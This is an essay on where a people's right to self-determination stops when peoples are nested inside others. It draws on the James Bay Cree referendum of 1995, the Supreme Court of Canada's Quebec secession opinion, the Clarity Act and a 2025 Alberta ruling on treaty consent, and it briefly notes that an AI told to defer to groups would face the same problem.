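# Peoples within peoples: where self-determination stops, from the James Bay Cree to a superintelligence

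## Self-determination and the problem of peoples inside peoples

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status and pursue its own economic, social and cultural development. The right belongs to the group, unlike freedom of speech, which belongs to each person. It became a theme of world politics around the end of the First World War. Lenin called for a radical version that would free every people under colonial rule, and in 1918 Woodrow Wilson, the American president, put forward a more moderate one with the peoples of Europe in mind. Wilson's narrower view prevailed, according to Wherrett's *Aboriginal Peoples and the 1995 Quebec Referendum* (1996), a background paper for the Canadian Parliament. The League of Nations recognized no positive right to secession, the withdrawal of a territory and its inhabitants from a state. Groups inside existing states received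 minority rights instead.

In 1945 the founders of the United Nations made respect for the "equal rights and self-determination of peoples" one of the organization's purposes in Article 1 of its Charter, though as a principle and not yet as a right. That changed with the end of the colonial empires. In 1960 the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, declared that all peoples have the right to self-determination. In 1966 it adopted two treaties, the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) and a covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. Both open with the same Article 1, under which all peoples have the right of self-determination and by virtue of it "freely determine their political status".

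The UN Human Rights Committee explained in *General comment No. 12* (1984) that states placed this article apart from and before the others because individuals cannot count on their own rights unless their people enjoys self-determination.

### A right without a definition

The states that agreed to all this never defined a people. Lawyers have instead listed features: a common language, history, culture, ethnicity, way of life and territory, and, more subjectively, the members' awareness of being a group and their will to protect its identity. A group can have each feature to a greater or lesser degree, and different features can give different answers about who is a people. Wherrett reports that in 1992 a legislative committee in Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, counted everyone living there as the Quebec people. That definition includes the Cree and Inuit of the north,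 whose ancestors lived there long before Quebec existed. Judged by language, history and way of life, however, they are peoples of their own, as several legal scholars have argued.

Governments have sometimes used the word "peoples" while rejecting its legal consequences. In its 1989 convention on "indigenous and tribal peoples", the International Labour Organization specified that its use of the term had no bearing on any rights that might go with it in international law. Wherrett attributes this clause to the concerns of several countries, especially Canada.

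Courts have had little chance to build up a body of decisions on who counts as a people, as they have on free speech and fair trials. According to *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right*, the two Covenants and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights are the only human rights treaties that proclaim the right to self-determination, and groups have limited means of bringing complaints about it under these treaties.

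The Supreme Court of Canada came closest to defining a "people" in *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), an advisory opinion on whether Quebec could leave Canada on its own authority. The court called the word's precise meaning "somewhat uncertain" but was clear that a people may be only part of a state's population. It reasoned that if the word covered only the whole populations of existing states, the right to self-determination would largely duplicate the protection that states already have for their territory, and it would be useless as a remedy.

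This is a good argument that a people can be smaller than a state, but it sets no lower limit on its size and does not address what happens when one people lives inside another. The judges did not need to go further to answer the question before them. They left open whether Quebecers were a people, whether such a people included everyone in the province or only some of its inhabitants, and what the position of the Aboriginal population was.

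### The limit at the borders of states

Territorial integrity is the principle that nobody may break up a state's territory without that state's consent. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter commits members not to threaten or use force against one another's territory. This commitment is among states, so a region that wants to leave is not a party to it. The General Assembly addressed the harder case of such regions in its *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970).

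The Assembly stated there that all peoples may determine their political status without outside interference. A people may do so by founding an independent state, by associating with or merging into an existing one, or by taking on any other status it freely chooses. A few paragraphs later, the Assembly added that nothing in those passages authorizes or encourages action that would "dismember or impair, totally or in part" the territory or political unity of an independent state. This protection is conditional on the state itself respecting equal rights and self-determination, and therefore having a government that represents the whole people of the territory, without distinction as to race, creed or color.

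The limit does not apply to colonies, because the same Declaration gives a colony's territory a status "separate and distinct" from that of the state that administers it. A colony that becomes independent therefore does not reduce the colonial power's territory, and the Assembly could call for both a speedy end to colonialism and the protection of borders without contradicting itself.

For everyone else, much depends on how one reads the condition. On one reading, it does little more than describe how states ought to behave, so territorial integrity comes first and secession is ruled out. On the other, a state that shuts a people out of its government loses the protection of its territorial integrity. Richard Falk, an international lawyer whom Wherrett quotes, found in the wording a "potential receptivity to and loopholes for" claims that earlier texts had excluded. The Assembly did not authorize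 secession, but it did not forbid a people to attempt it either. The Supreme Court of Canada likewise found that international law as a whole contains no right of a region to secede unilaterally and no explicit denial of one.

The Canadian judges considered three situations in which a right to leave might nevertheless arise. Colonial peoples have it beyond dispute, and so does a people under alien subjugation or exploitation, for example under foreign military occupation. The judges were unsure whether established law also gives the right to a group that cannot get meaningful access to government in an ordinary state. They saw no need to settle the matter, because Quebecers plainly had access. The prime minister of Canada had come from Quebec for close to 40 of the previous 50 years.

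The next good opportunity to settle the matter came when Kosovo declared independence from Serbia. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration complied with international law, as the court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 July 2010* (2010) records. The judges read the question narrowly. According to *An Analysis of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion* (2010), they considered the extent of self-determination, and any right of "remedial secession" (a right to leave that only seriously wronged groups would have), to lie beyond the question, so they left both issues unresolved.

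### Governing oneself inside a state, and leaving it

These limits still leave room for self-determination, because it does not always mean independence. Lawyers distinguish between internal and external self-determination. Internal self-determination is a people's pursuit of its political, economic, social and cultural development within an existing state. External self-determination is a people's choice of its standing among states, including secession. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a people normally fulfills its right internally and that an external right arises only in extreme cases. On this view, a people can have a great deal of say over its own life without changing the state's borders.

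The distinction was central to the negotiations over Indigenous peoples. A UN working group set up in 1982 spent years on a draft, and the main dispute was over the right to self-determination. Indigenous representatives wanted it without restriction, and state representatives resisted. Erica-Irene Daes, who chaired the group, held that Indigenous peoples generally did not aspire to states of their own, and she described their self-determination as autonomy within existing states. The General Assembly finally adopted a compromise, the United Nations' *Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007). Article 3 applies the sentence from the 1966 Covenants to Indigenous peoples almost word for word, including the right to freely determine their political status. Article 4 then describes the exercise of the right as autonomy or self-government in "internal and local affairs", with the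 means to pay for it. Later articles specify what this can include, such as schools in a people's own language, its own legal customs, and rights over land it has traditionally owned or used.

Article 46 of the 2007 Declaration limits self-determination by repeating the 1970 warning against dismembering states, but it drops the condition that a state's government represent the whole people. Taken alone, this looks like a stricter rule for Indigenous peoples than for others. The preamble softens it, because it bars anyone from using the Declaration to deny any people a right of self-determination exercised in line with international law. An Indigenous people with a claim under the older condition can therefore argue that it still has one. It is uncertain how a court would weigh the two passages. The Assembly proclaimed the Declaration as "a standard of achievement", and it is not a treaty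 like the Covenants.

A people inside a state can usually claim self-government (internal self-determination) but not independence (external self-determination). This distinction sorts claims well while the surrounding state stays intact, but badly once part of that state is seceding.

### A country, a region and a valley

A country may contain a region where most people speak a different language, and that region may contain a valley where most people speak a third. If a majority in the region votes for independence but a large majority in the valley votes against it, the region's leaders can argue that they are a people and that a people decides its own political status. The valley's leaders can make the same argument against the region.

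A nested people is a group that claims to be a people and whose members and land lie inside the territory of another group that makes the same claim. The valley is a nested people, and so is the region if the country's population regards itself as a single people. In the regress, the same claim to self-determination is applied to smaller and smaller groups, from country to region to valley, and then perhaps to a village at the valley's mouth where most people voted yes. A stopping rule is any rule that ends the regress by separating the groups that may decide their status from those that may not.

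The region needs a reason to deny the valley self-determination that the country could not use equally well against the region. If the region's leaders say that their territory is indivisible, the country's leaders believe the same of theirs. Wherrett reports a question raised during the argument over Quebec: "if Canada is divisible, is not Quebec divisible also?"

Existing law has a stopping rule of a kind, which keeps independent states whole, apart from the exceptional cases, and offers the peoples inside them self-government. This works tolerably while the region remains in the country, since neither the region nor the valley may leave on its own authority and both may ask for more control over their affairs. But suppose the region becomes a state, either because the country agrees or because the region takes control of its land and other governments recognize the result. The Supreme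 Court of Canada acknowledged that an unlawful secession might succeed through such control and recognition. The principle that protected the country's territory against the region would then protect the region's territory against the valley, even though nobody in the valley had changed their mind.

It is also unclear whether the valley's claim is to internal or external self-determination. Its people want no state of their own and ask only to stay in the existing state, which sounds internal. But if they succeed, the new state's border will not run where the region's leaders want it, which sounds external. The James Bay Cree of northern Quebec were in this position when they voted in October 1995 against leaving Canada with a sovereign Quebec. They presented their claim as a choice of political status, not as secession.

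The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Suppose that developers or governments instruct a powerful AI system to defer to what groups of people choose for themselves. Some would extend this idea to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and have it respect collective selves (groups with a will of their own that others should respect) at every scale. When the region votes, such a system cannot defer to both the region's choice and the valley's. Before it can defer to anyone, it needs an answer to the question of which groups count. If the people who built it have not supplied one, the system will have to go beyond deferring and settle the question itself.

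## The James Bay Cree vote of October 1995

The James Bay Cree are an Indigenous people who live in nine communities in northern Quebec, south of the Inuit. They numbered about 12,000 in the mid-1990s. Their land, Eeyou Istchee, covers about 400,000 square kilometers, an area roughly the size of Norway. In a 1994 speech in Washington, *The Status and Rights of the James Bay Crees*, Grand Chief Matthew Coon Come described them as a people with their own language, legal system, traditions and beliefs, held together by the land they share. His description includes most of the features lawyers use to identify a people.

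On 30 October 1995 Quebec held a referendum on becoming a sovereign state. Six days earlier the Cree had held their own vote on whether Quebec could take them out of Canada with it. Much of the dispute was about the province's borders, so it matters how the Cree came to live inside them.

### How Cree land became part of Quebec

In 1670 Charles II of England granted the whole area that drains into Hudson Bay to the Hudson's Bay Company and named it Rupert's Land. Canada bought the territory in 1870, three years after the Canadian federation formed, and later passed pieces of it to the provinces. A law of 1898 moved Quebec's northern boundary up to the Eastmain River, which runs into James Bay. A second law, in 1912, added the land from there to Hudson Bay, Ungava Bay and the Labrador coast. The two transfers make up the northern two-thirds of the present province, according to Sheppard's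 *The Cree Intervention in the Canadian Supreme Court Reference on Quebec Secession*.

Sheppard, one of the Cree's lawyers, adds that the transfers took place without the Cree's knowledge or consent. Coon Come said the same of the 1870 transfer. Both men spoke for the Cree, but the 1912 law fits their account. It obliged Quebec to recognize the rights of the area's Indians to the same extent as Canada had elsewhere, and to obtain their surrender of the land. Parliament therefore knew that the inhabitants had not given the land up. Quebec did nothing to meet this obligation for almost 60 years, and by Coon Come's account no provincial official came to Cree territory until 1963.

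This history makes it hard to call Eeyou Istchee long-standing Quebec territory. It does not by itself favor Canada over Quebec, because Canada did not ask the Cree in 1870 either. The Cree claim to a special tie with Canada rests more on a treaty they signed a century later.

### The hydroelectric project and the 1975 Agreement

In 1971 the Quebec government announced a huge hydroelectric project in Cree territory without consulting the Cree. The Cree and the Inuit went to court in 1972. In November 1973 Justice Albert Malouf ordered construction to stop, but Quebec's Court of Appeal overturned his order. Coon Come recalled that the province had called the Cree "squatters", and that the appeal judges treated the royal grant of 1670 as having extinguished Cree rights. The parties settled before the Supreme Court of Canada could hear a further appeal.

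The Cree, the Inuit, Quebec and Canada signed the settlement, the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement, on 11 November 1975. It was Canada's first modern land treaty with Indigenous peoples. The Cree and Inuit surrendered their rights to the land in return for $232.5 million over 21 years, a degree of self-government, and specific rights over three categories of land.

The Grand Council of the Crees (2025), which signed for the Cree, gave the sizes of the land categories in a brief to Quebec's legislature. Category I, where the Cree communities are, covers about 5,500 square kilometers. Category II, where the Cree have exclusive rights to hunt, fish and trap, covers about 70,000. The remaining four-fifths of Eeyou Istchee is Category III, where the Cree now share a regional government with non-Indigenous local authorities.

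Quebec also got a settlement of its rights in the north, which it badly wanted. John Ciaccia, its chief negotiator, told the legislature that the 1912 law had left a "cloud" over the region and that the Agreement removed any lingering dispute about those rights. So twenty years before the referendum, Quebec's own negotiator had treated its hold on the north as open to dispute until the Cree and Inuit signed.

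The Cree have described the Agreement in very different ways. Coon Come said in 1994 that they had entered into it under "duress and real oppression". The Grand Council's 2025 brief describes it as the start of a partnership, though one that Quebec neglected for the first 25 years. Relations improved after a new agreement in 2002, which probably explains some of the change in tone. According to *The aftermath of signing the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement*, many Cree communities opposed signing in 1975, but the Grand Council decided for all of them.

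Two parts of the Agreement became important once Quebec prepared to leave Canada. The first divided obligations toward the Cree between the federal and provincial governments, and Parliament affirmed its "special responsibility" to them when it approved the Agreement. The second barred the other parties from changing the terms without the consent of the Cree or the Inuit, depending on whose rights were affected. Sheppard finds a consent requirement in every chapter.

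### The sovereignty bill and the Cree Commission

In September 1994 the Parti Québécois, which seeks independence for Quebec, won the provincial election, and its leader, Jacques Parizeau, became premier. He had promised a referendum within a year. At their assembly in August, before the election, the Cree had given their leaders a mandate to hold a separate Cree vote if Quebec held a referendum.

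In December the new government published a draft bill on sovereignty, and in February 1995 the Cree announced a commission, which included elders and young people, to hear what their own people thought. Roslin's *Separatists stagger toward referendum* (1995) quotes Coon Come's complaint that the draft took the Cree's historic relationship with Canada and declared it subject to Quebec. He summed up the government's attitude as "We can but you Indians can't."

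The final bill came before the legislature on 7 September 1995. It provided for a new constitution that would recognize the existing constitutional rights of Aboriginal nations, but only in a manner "consistent with the territorial integrity of Quebec". Quebec would keep its existing boundaries. Aboriginal nations would have the right to govern themselves on lands they fully owned and to take part in Quebec's development. If full ownership meant Category I land, self-government would have covered a little over 1% of Eeyou Istchee.

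Quebec's government planned to offer Canada an economic and political partnership and to declare independence if negotiations failed. On 8 September a judge of Quebec's Superior Court found that such a unilateral declaration would violate the Canadian constitution, but the government went ahead with the referendum.

The Cree Commission held 14 hearings in 10 communities during August and September. Its mandate covered Cree institutions, the environment and the Cree way of life as well as sovereignty. Its report, *The Voice of a Nation on Self-Determination*, affirmed that the Cree opposed any secession without their consent and wanted to keep their relationship with the federal government.

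### The Cree and Inuit votes

The Cree voted on 24 October. The ballot asked whether they consented, as a people, to the Quebec government separating them and their traditional territory from Canada if the province voted Yes. Gregoire (1995) reported in *The Crees have spoken* that about 5,000 people came back from hunting camps to vote and that officials polled others by helicopter. Of 6,380 eligible voters, 77% took part, and 96.3% of those who took part voted to stay with Canada.

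About 4,900 people voted, some 4,700 of them against separation. The No voters made up about 74% of everyone entitled to vote, so the No side would have won even if everyone who didn't vote had voted Yes. An assembly had called for the vote more than a year in advance, and a commission had traveled from community to community before the Cree settled on an answer. If a group must see itself as a people and have the will to protect its identity in order to count as one, this is strong evidence that the Cree met both conditions.

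The ballot let voters only consent or refuse, so the result does not show which alternative to an independent Quebec they preferred. Roslin reports that the Cree had earlier floated a question that let voters choose between staying in an independent Quebec, remaining in Canada, and becoming a separate country. On the actual ballot, a voter who most wanted a Cree state had to vote No along with those who wanted to remain in Canada. The commission's report makes it likely that most wanted to remain in Canada. The phrase "as a people" in the question also assumed the disputed point that the Cree were a people, because even a Yes voter answered as a member of one.

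The Inuit held their own vote the same week, on the simpler question of whether Quebec should become sovereign. About 75% of eligible voters took part, and 96% of them voted no, compared with 94% in a similar vote in 1980. Wherrett dates the 1995 vote to 29 October, but Sheppard puts it on 25 October and cites a newspaper report of the result from 27 October, so the earlier date is almost certainly closer to the truth. The Inuit voted on the future of the whole province, whereas the Cree left that decision to Quebecers and voted only on whether they and their land would be part of a sovereign Quebec.

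Six days after the Cree vote, Quebecers rejected sovereignty by 50.58% to 49.42%. Many Aboriginal people who usually stay away from provincial votes took part in this one, and more than 95% of Aboriginal voters chose No. The Cree had stated repeatedly that Quebec's result would not bind them, and their own vote put that refusal on record. In doing so, they tried to rule out the argument that people who take part in a referendum accept its outcome. Because Quebec voted No, there was no test of whether their refusal would have been respected.

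The Cree vote had no legal force of its own. In January 1996 Coon Come was still urging the prime minister to formally declare support in Parliament for the Cree decision to remain in Canada. The Quebec referendum was similar in this respect, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1998 that even a clear Yes from Quebecers would have no direct legal effect, though it would oblige the other parties to negotiate.

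It is also unclear what would have happened if one Cree community had disagreed with the rest. Wherrett and Gregoire both give a single result for the whole nation. Only about 180 people can have voted Yes, and even together they could have formed a majority only in a community where fewer than about 360 people voted. But the ballot question covered the Cree and their territory as one unit, and nothing in its wording would have let a dissenting village go with Quebec. When the 1975 Agreement was signed, the Grand Council decided for communities that objected, which suggests that the Cree leadership would have insisted on a common decision. Non-Indigenous residents raise a similar problem, because some of them also lived on the land in question but the ballot asked only for the consent of the Cree.

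### The claim of a right to stay

The Cree did not seek independence or claim a right to it. Coon Come told an audience in Washington that they were "not secessionists", and that self-determination gives no right to secede from a state that respects human rights. He held Quebec to the same standard and argued, as the Supreme Court of Canada later would, that Quebecers already had a large share in governing the country. The Cree had worse grievances, but they pursued them in the courts and at the United Nations.

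The Cree claimed the right not to be moved out of Canada. Coon Come said Quebec's leaders were telling the Cree that they were already in "the canoe of independence" and could not stay on the dry land of Canada. He also drew on Woodrow Wilson, who had denied that anyone had the right to hand peoples from one sovereign to another like property.

*Sovereign injustice* (1995), a 494-page study that the lawyer Paul Joffe wrote for the Grand Council, sets out the full legal case. It came out in the month of the vote and updated a study that the Cree had submitted to the UN Commission on Human Rights in 1992. As Wherrett summarizes it, Joffe argued that Aboriginal peoples' right to self-determination includes a right to stay in Canada, and that no rule of Canadian or international law would automatically turn Quebec's provincial boundaries into the borders of a state. He also argued that the 1975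 Agreement had created permanent federal obligations, which Quebec could not take over unilaterally, and that taking the Cree by force would undermine Quebec's claim to be acting democratically. This last argument needs the fewest legal premises and is perhaps the hardest for a supporter of Quebec's independence to answer, since it relies on the movement's own reason for leaving Canada.

The Cree also made a more specific argument from their treaty. Sheppard writes that they had signed an agreement with two governments and relied on each to keep the other in check. If Canada dropped out, they would be left with one government and a new constitution they had never negotiated. They saw this as a change to the Agreement, which required their consent to any change. They also argued that, by constitutional convention, no amendment affecting Aboriginal rights could pass without Aboriginal consent.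 The text of the constitution promises less. Wherrett describes a commitment to hold a conference with Aboriginal representatives before certain amendments, which does not give them a veto.

When the Cree later took their case to the Supreme Court of Canada, their lawyers compressed the argument from self-determination into four steps, which Sheppard sets out:

1. The Canadian constitution recognizes the rights of Aboriginal peoples, including the Cree, specifically as peoples.
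2. Under international law, only peoples have a right to self-determination, so the Cree have one.
3. This right is not a right to secede, but it can become one under oppression or colonial rule.
4. For Quebec to carry the Cree from one state into another against their will would be a neo-colonial act. It would entitle them to secede from the new state or, before that, to call on Canada to prevent their removal.

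The Cree did assert a right to secede, but only from an independent Quebec that had already incorporated them. They presented this as a consequence of their right to stay in Canada, and it would apply only if that right had already been violated.

The fourth step is the most open to challenge. A supporter of Quebec's position could reply that the province had promised to respect Cree rights, and that a change of government in the capital is not colonial rule. Coon Come answered the first point by saying that he had not come to ask how an independent Quebec would treat his people, because the wrong lay in the process itself. On this view, even a generous Quebec would wrong the Cree by taking them without asking.

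That answer raises a problem, because votes on independence always leave some people in a state they did not choose. If moving them without consent were enough to make the process colonial, any district that voted No could demand to stay in Canada. English-speaking suburbs of Montreal could have made the demand in Coon Come's words. The Cree could distinguish themselves because they were a people with a treaty and a homeland that had come into Quebec without their consent. Their right to stay therefore depended on first showing that they were a people, and they and Quebec disagreed about how to apply that term.

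The right to stay would not have helped a Cree village that wanted to join an independent Quebec, because the village would have been asking to leave Canada. The Cree could therefore have refused such a village without contradicting their case against Quebec. But the right favors whichever state was there first, and the Cree had not chosen Canada in 1870.

The Grand Council of the Crees kept making the case after the referendum with a shorter book of 250 pages, published in February 1998, the month the Supreme Court heard arguments on Quebec's secession. *Never Without Consent* extended the conclusion to Aboriginal peoples in general, arguing that a future Quebec state could not legitimately include any of them by force.

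### The Quebec government's position

In September 1995 David Cliche, the Quebec government's spokesman on native affairs, appeared before the Cree Commission and said that the province's borders could not change. He said Quebec could leave Canada without Cree consent. It would need their consent only to change the James Bay Agreement, he said, which it did not intend to do. An independent Quebec would take over Canada's obligations.

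Cliche accepts the Cree's treaty rights but disputes what counts as a change to them. He holds that the Agreement would survive if the Cree received the same benefits from a different government, whereas the Cree regarded the identity of the parties as one of its terms. His view is easiest to accept for the parts of the Agreement that concern money and services, which either government could provide. It is much weaker for the federal government's role as a check on the province, because Quebec could not protect the Cree from itself.

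Parizeau and Lucien Bouchard, who led the separatist party in the federal Parliament, rejected the Cree claim more directly, denying that Aboriginal peoples had the same right to self-determination as Quebecers. They said that under international law Quebec would keep its borders after secession, and a 1992 opinion by five international lawyers supported this view. Once other countries recognized the new state, jurisdiction over its Aboriginal peoples would pass to it.

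Coon Come also said in his Washington speech that when the Cree decided to hold their own vote, Parizeau answered that they would have to respect the result of Quebec's. By Coon Come's account, Parizeau also said that the Cree had no valid claim to their territory because the Agreement had extinguished their rights. The Cree did surrender land rights in 1975, but a person can give up ownership of land without giving up a say in which country it belongs to. Quebecers who owned no land could vote on 30 October.

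Supporters of independence also found it absurd that 12,000 Cree and 10,000 Inuit should decide the status of such a large area. Bouchard pointed out that Quebec was the only nation of seven million in the Western world without a state, and Coon Come replied that New York City could say the same. His reply exposes a gap in Bouchard's argument, because size alone does not make a population a nation, but it leaves open whether a group can be too small to control so much land.

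By Coon Come's estimate, Cree territory produced about half of Quebec's electricity, worth some $2 billion a year, and a Quebec without that territory would be smaller and poorer than the province was. Jacques Brassard, who soon became a prominent member of the Parizeau government, said in May 1994 that an independent Quebec would maintain order with the laws, courts and police of a modern state. Coon Come took this as a warning to the Cree.

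Supporters of independence disagreed about the Cree. Daniel Turp, a law professor who advised Bouchard, had written in 1992 that Aboriginal peoples had a right to self-determination equal to Quebec's, and that their claim was much more legitimate than that of the province's French speakers and everyone else of European descent. José Woehrling, another legal scholar, concluded that if Quebec declared independence unilaterally, it could secede peacefully and keep all its territory only by reaching an agreement with its Aboriginal peoples. The political scientist Reg Whitaker, whom Wherrett also cites, thought the Aboriginal claim was morally much stronger, but that Quebecers had more power and more capacity to run a state.

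### The federal government's statements

The federal government had reasons to support the Cree, since their claim made secession less attractive. Ron Irwin, the minister of Indian affairs, said in May 1994 that Aboriginal peoples had the right to stay in Canada with their territories if Quebec seceded. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien defended him and pointed out that the constitution guaranteed Quebec's borders as a province but not as an independent country. In October 1995 Irwin told a meeting of chiefs that the government would protect Aboriginal peoples in Quebec and their lands if the province voted to leave.

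Otherwise, ministers said little about the matter before the referendum. In early 1996, Chrétien and Stéphane Dion, the minister responsible for relations with the provinces, suggested that regions of Quebec might be entitled to remain in Canada. This went further than Irwin's statements, which were about peoples, and further than the Cree case required, because a region can be any area whose inhabitants would rather stay.

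Supporters of independence accused Ottawa of conspiring with Aboriginal leaders to block secession. Coon Come called the charge untrue and paternalistic, and later events suggest that the alliance had limits. According to Sheppard, when the federal government brought its case about Quebec's secession to the Supreme Court, it tried to keep the judges from discussing Aboriginal concerns. But the lawyer the court appointed to argue Quebec's side acknowledged that the Cree were a people with the same right to self-determination as French-speaking Quebecers.

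### The same dispute since 2025

In 2025 the Quebec government proposed a constitution for the province, under which the Quebec people has a right to self-determination and Quebec's territory is indivisible. The Grand Council objected in its brief that the government was claiming for Quebecers a right that it refused to Indigenous peoples. It doubted that Eeyou Istchee could be part of Quebec's "historical homeland", since Quebec's jurisdiction there was recent and depended on the 1975 Agreement. It did not say what the Cree would do if Quebec left Canada, but said the question should be addressed "if and when the need arises" and reserved the Cree's rights until then.

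Coon Come has since applied the argument to Alberta. In July 2026 he helped bring a resolution before the Assembly of First Nations, the national organization of First Nations chiefs, according to NetNewsLedger's *AFN Chiefs Pass Emergency Resolution Opposing Alberta Separation* (2026). The chiefs voted to oppose any separation of Alberta without the participation and consent of the First Nations it would affect. Days earlier, chiefs from Quebec had met chiefs from Alberta, described their experience of Quebec's referendum campaigns, and stressed that governments must treat First Nations as holders of distinct rights, not as part of a province's general population.

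The Parti Québécois returned to power in Quebec on 5 October 2026. It won 59 seats, five short of a majority, according to CityNews' *Carney says Canada at 'crucial time' in conversation with Quebec premier-designate* (2026). Its leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, has promised another referendum on sovereignty, though not before Donald Trump leaves office in 2029.

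## Consent as a limit: Canadian rulings from 1998 to 2026

The 1995 referendum did not settle whether Quebec could take the Cree out of Canada against their will. Canadian judges have since asked what a province owes, before it leaves, to groups that already hold treaties or constitutional rights, and have not tried to define a people. Their answers suggest a rule for where self-determination stops, under which a seceding province must deal with those groups and nobody else inside it has a separate claim. How far this rule protects those groups depends on whether "deal with" means hearing them out, negotiating with them or obtaining their consent.

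### The 1998 opinion and the duty to negotiate

In its 1998 opinion, the Supreme Court of Canada found that neither the Canadian constitution nor international law gave Quebec a right to secede unilaterally, meaning without first negotiating with the federal government and the other provinces. The constitution does not mention secession, so the judges treated it as a constitutional amendment, which requires negotiation.

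The judges derived a duty to negotiate from four principles they found beneath the constitution's text: federalism, democracy, the rule of law and the protection of minorities. Quebec could not claim that a Yes vote obliged Canada to accept secession and negotiate only the details, but Canada could not ignore a clear majority of Quebecers voting to leave on a clear question. The majorities in Quebec and in Canada as a whole would both be legitimate, and neither would "trump" the other.

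In the regress, each group claims the final word over its territory, but the court gave it to nobody. It ruled that a vote to leave starts a negotiation, and that the negotiators must consider the interests of the smaller peoples inside the province.

The judges expected borders to be discussed in any secession talks. They noted that Aboriginal peoples rely on the constitution to protect their rights, and that nobody seriously thought the country could be "effortlessly separated" along Quebec's provincial boundaries. But they did not rule on the Cree claim to stay in Canada. They acknowledged the arguments about the northern lands and reasoned that these concerns arose from Quebec's claim that it could leave unilaterally. Since Quebec had no such right, and a lawful secession would go through talks "in which aboriginal interests would be taken into account", they saw no need to explore the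 matter further.

This reasoning doesn't cover the cases that worried the Cree most. The judges accepted that Quebec might secede unlawfully and still win recognition, in which case there might be no talks at which to raise Cree interests. Lawful talks might also end with Canada and Quebec agreeing on terms that the Cree rejected. The court did not say whether such an agreement could stand, and it held that judges could not supervise the political side of the negotiations. It said that a government that ignored the rights of others would have more trouble getting foreign states to recognize it. That is a weak protection for a small people because, as the judges also noted, foreign states consider their own interests when deciding whom to recognize.

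### The Clarity Act

In June 2000 Parliament passed the Clarity Act to settle some of the political questions that the court had left to politicians. Justice Colin Feasby (2025), in *Chief Electoral Officer of Alberta v Sylvestre*, a ruling on a proposed independence vote in Alberta, explains how it works:

1. Within 30 days after a province releases its referendum question, the House of Commons decides whether the question is clear. A question that asks only for a mandate to negotiate does not qualify.
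2. After a Yes vote, the House decides whether a clear majority has expressed a clear will to leave. It considers the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it finds relevant.
3. If the House finds either the question or the majority unclear, the federal government may not negotiate.

At both stages the House must consider the views of representatives of the Aboriginal peoples, especially those in the province concerned when it is judging the question. No federal minister may then propose an amendment for secession until the government has "addressed" certain subjects in talks, including the rights and territorial claims of Aboriginal peoples and any changes to the province's borders. By including borders, Parliament accepted that a province might leave with less land than it has now.

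However, a government can address a claim without settling it. A federal government that discussed the Cree claim for a year and then conceded the whole north to Quebec could argue that it had complied. Under the Act, Aboriginal representatives only advise the House of Commons. Quebec does not accept the arrangement, and its legislature responded in 2000 with its own statute on the rights of the Quebec people and state.

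### Whether Alberta could replace Canada as a treaty partner

Alberta's courts have gone further than the Supreme Court did, because of a provincial law on petitions. The Citizen Initiative Act of 2021 lets a voter who collects enough signatures bring about a referendum. In July 2025 Mitch Sylvestre, an independence advocate, applied to start a petition asking whether Alberta should "become a sovereign country and cease to be a province in Canada". At the time, the Act barred proposals that would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms or the constitution's protection of Aboriginal and treaty rights. Alberta's chief electoral officer asked the Court of King's Bench whether Sylvestre's proposal would do so.

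Sylvestre and the Alberta government argued that a Yes vote has no legal effect by itself and so cannot contravene anyone's rights. Feasby thought this reading would make the Act's safeguard useless. On 5 December 2025 he ruled on independence itself, as if it had already happened. He assumed only that Alberta would have the ordinary powers of a state, including control over its borders and citizenship.

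Most of Alberta lies within the areas of Treaty 6 (1876), Treaty 7 (1877) and Treaty 8 (1899), three of the Numbered Treaties between the Crown and First Nations that opened the west to settlement. Alberta became a province in 1905. Feasby regarded First Nations' consent to settlement as legally necessary for the province's creation. In northern Quebec, by contrast, the treaty came decades after the province received the land.

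Sylvestre argued that the treaties would survive Alberta's independence, with a different government as the other party. The First Nations had made them with the Crown, he said, and the Crown can be divided. Its obligations had passed from London to Ottawa as Canada became independent, and they could pass from Ottawa to Alberta in the same way.

Feasby gave two reasons for rejecting this. First, the Supreme Court had held in 2014 that the Crown is a single entity within Canada, whose powers the federal and provincial governments exercise according to the constitution, so a foreign state could not inherit a share of it. Feasby noted that the legal scholar Kent McNeil considers this doctrine obsolete, but as a trial judge he had to follow it. Second, he found a practical argument from the First Nations "far more compelling". Whoever the formal party to the treaties was, Canada has been mainly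 responsible for carrying them out for nearly 150 years, and independence would put another government in its place.

He then asked whether such a change requires the consent of the First Nations, and looked for the answer in three bodies of law.

- In contract law, a party can transfer its benefits to someone else, but it cannot transfer its obligations unless the other side agrees.
- In international law, a state can withdraw from a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties.
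- In Cree law, according to the evidence of the law professor Darcy Lindberg, treaties create a form of kinship under a principle called *wâhkôtowin*. One relative cannot take the place of another.

The court had less evidence on Blackfoot law, because no comparable expert testified, but that evidence supported the same conclusion. Feasby concluded that First Nations do not have to accept an independent Alberta as a treaty partner or sign a replacement agreement with it.

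The conclusion is strong because it holds whether one thinks of a treaty as a contract, an international agreement or a family tie. Sylvestre's analogy with Canada's independence still deserves weight, since the treaties survived that change. But the English case of 1982 on which he relied gives him limited support. One of the three judges held that the treaty rights had come from the Crown in right of Canada, and another doubted that Britain had ever been the party to the treaties. If they were right, Canada's independence did not replace one treaty party with another.

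Feasby's reasoning also weakens the Quebec government's claim that it could take over Canada's obligations under the James Bay Agreement. Quebec had already signed the Agreement, so its independence would remove one of the two governments from it. Feasby thought that removing a treaty party without consent was so clear a breach that it needed no analysis. Quebec's courts do not have to follow an Alberta trial judge, but if they disagreed, they would have to explain why he was wrong.

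### Treaty areas and an international border

Independence would also contravene the treaties by putting an international border through the land they cover. Treaty 8 promises First Nations the right to hunt, trap and fish throughout an area that covers parts of three provinces and the Northwest Territories. The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation, which lives near Lake Athabasca in Alberta's northeastern corner, gave evidence that its members have cabins and campsites in Saskatchewan and the Northwest Territories. Its hunters routinely cross those boundaries by canoe, snowmobile or pickup truck, carrying rifles and ammunition. In 1899 the government's treaty commissioners reported that they had solemnly promised First Nations the same freedom to hunt and fish after the treaty as before it.

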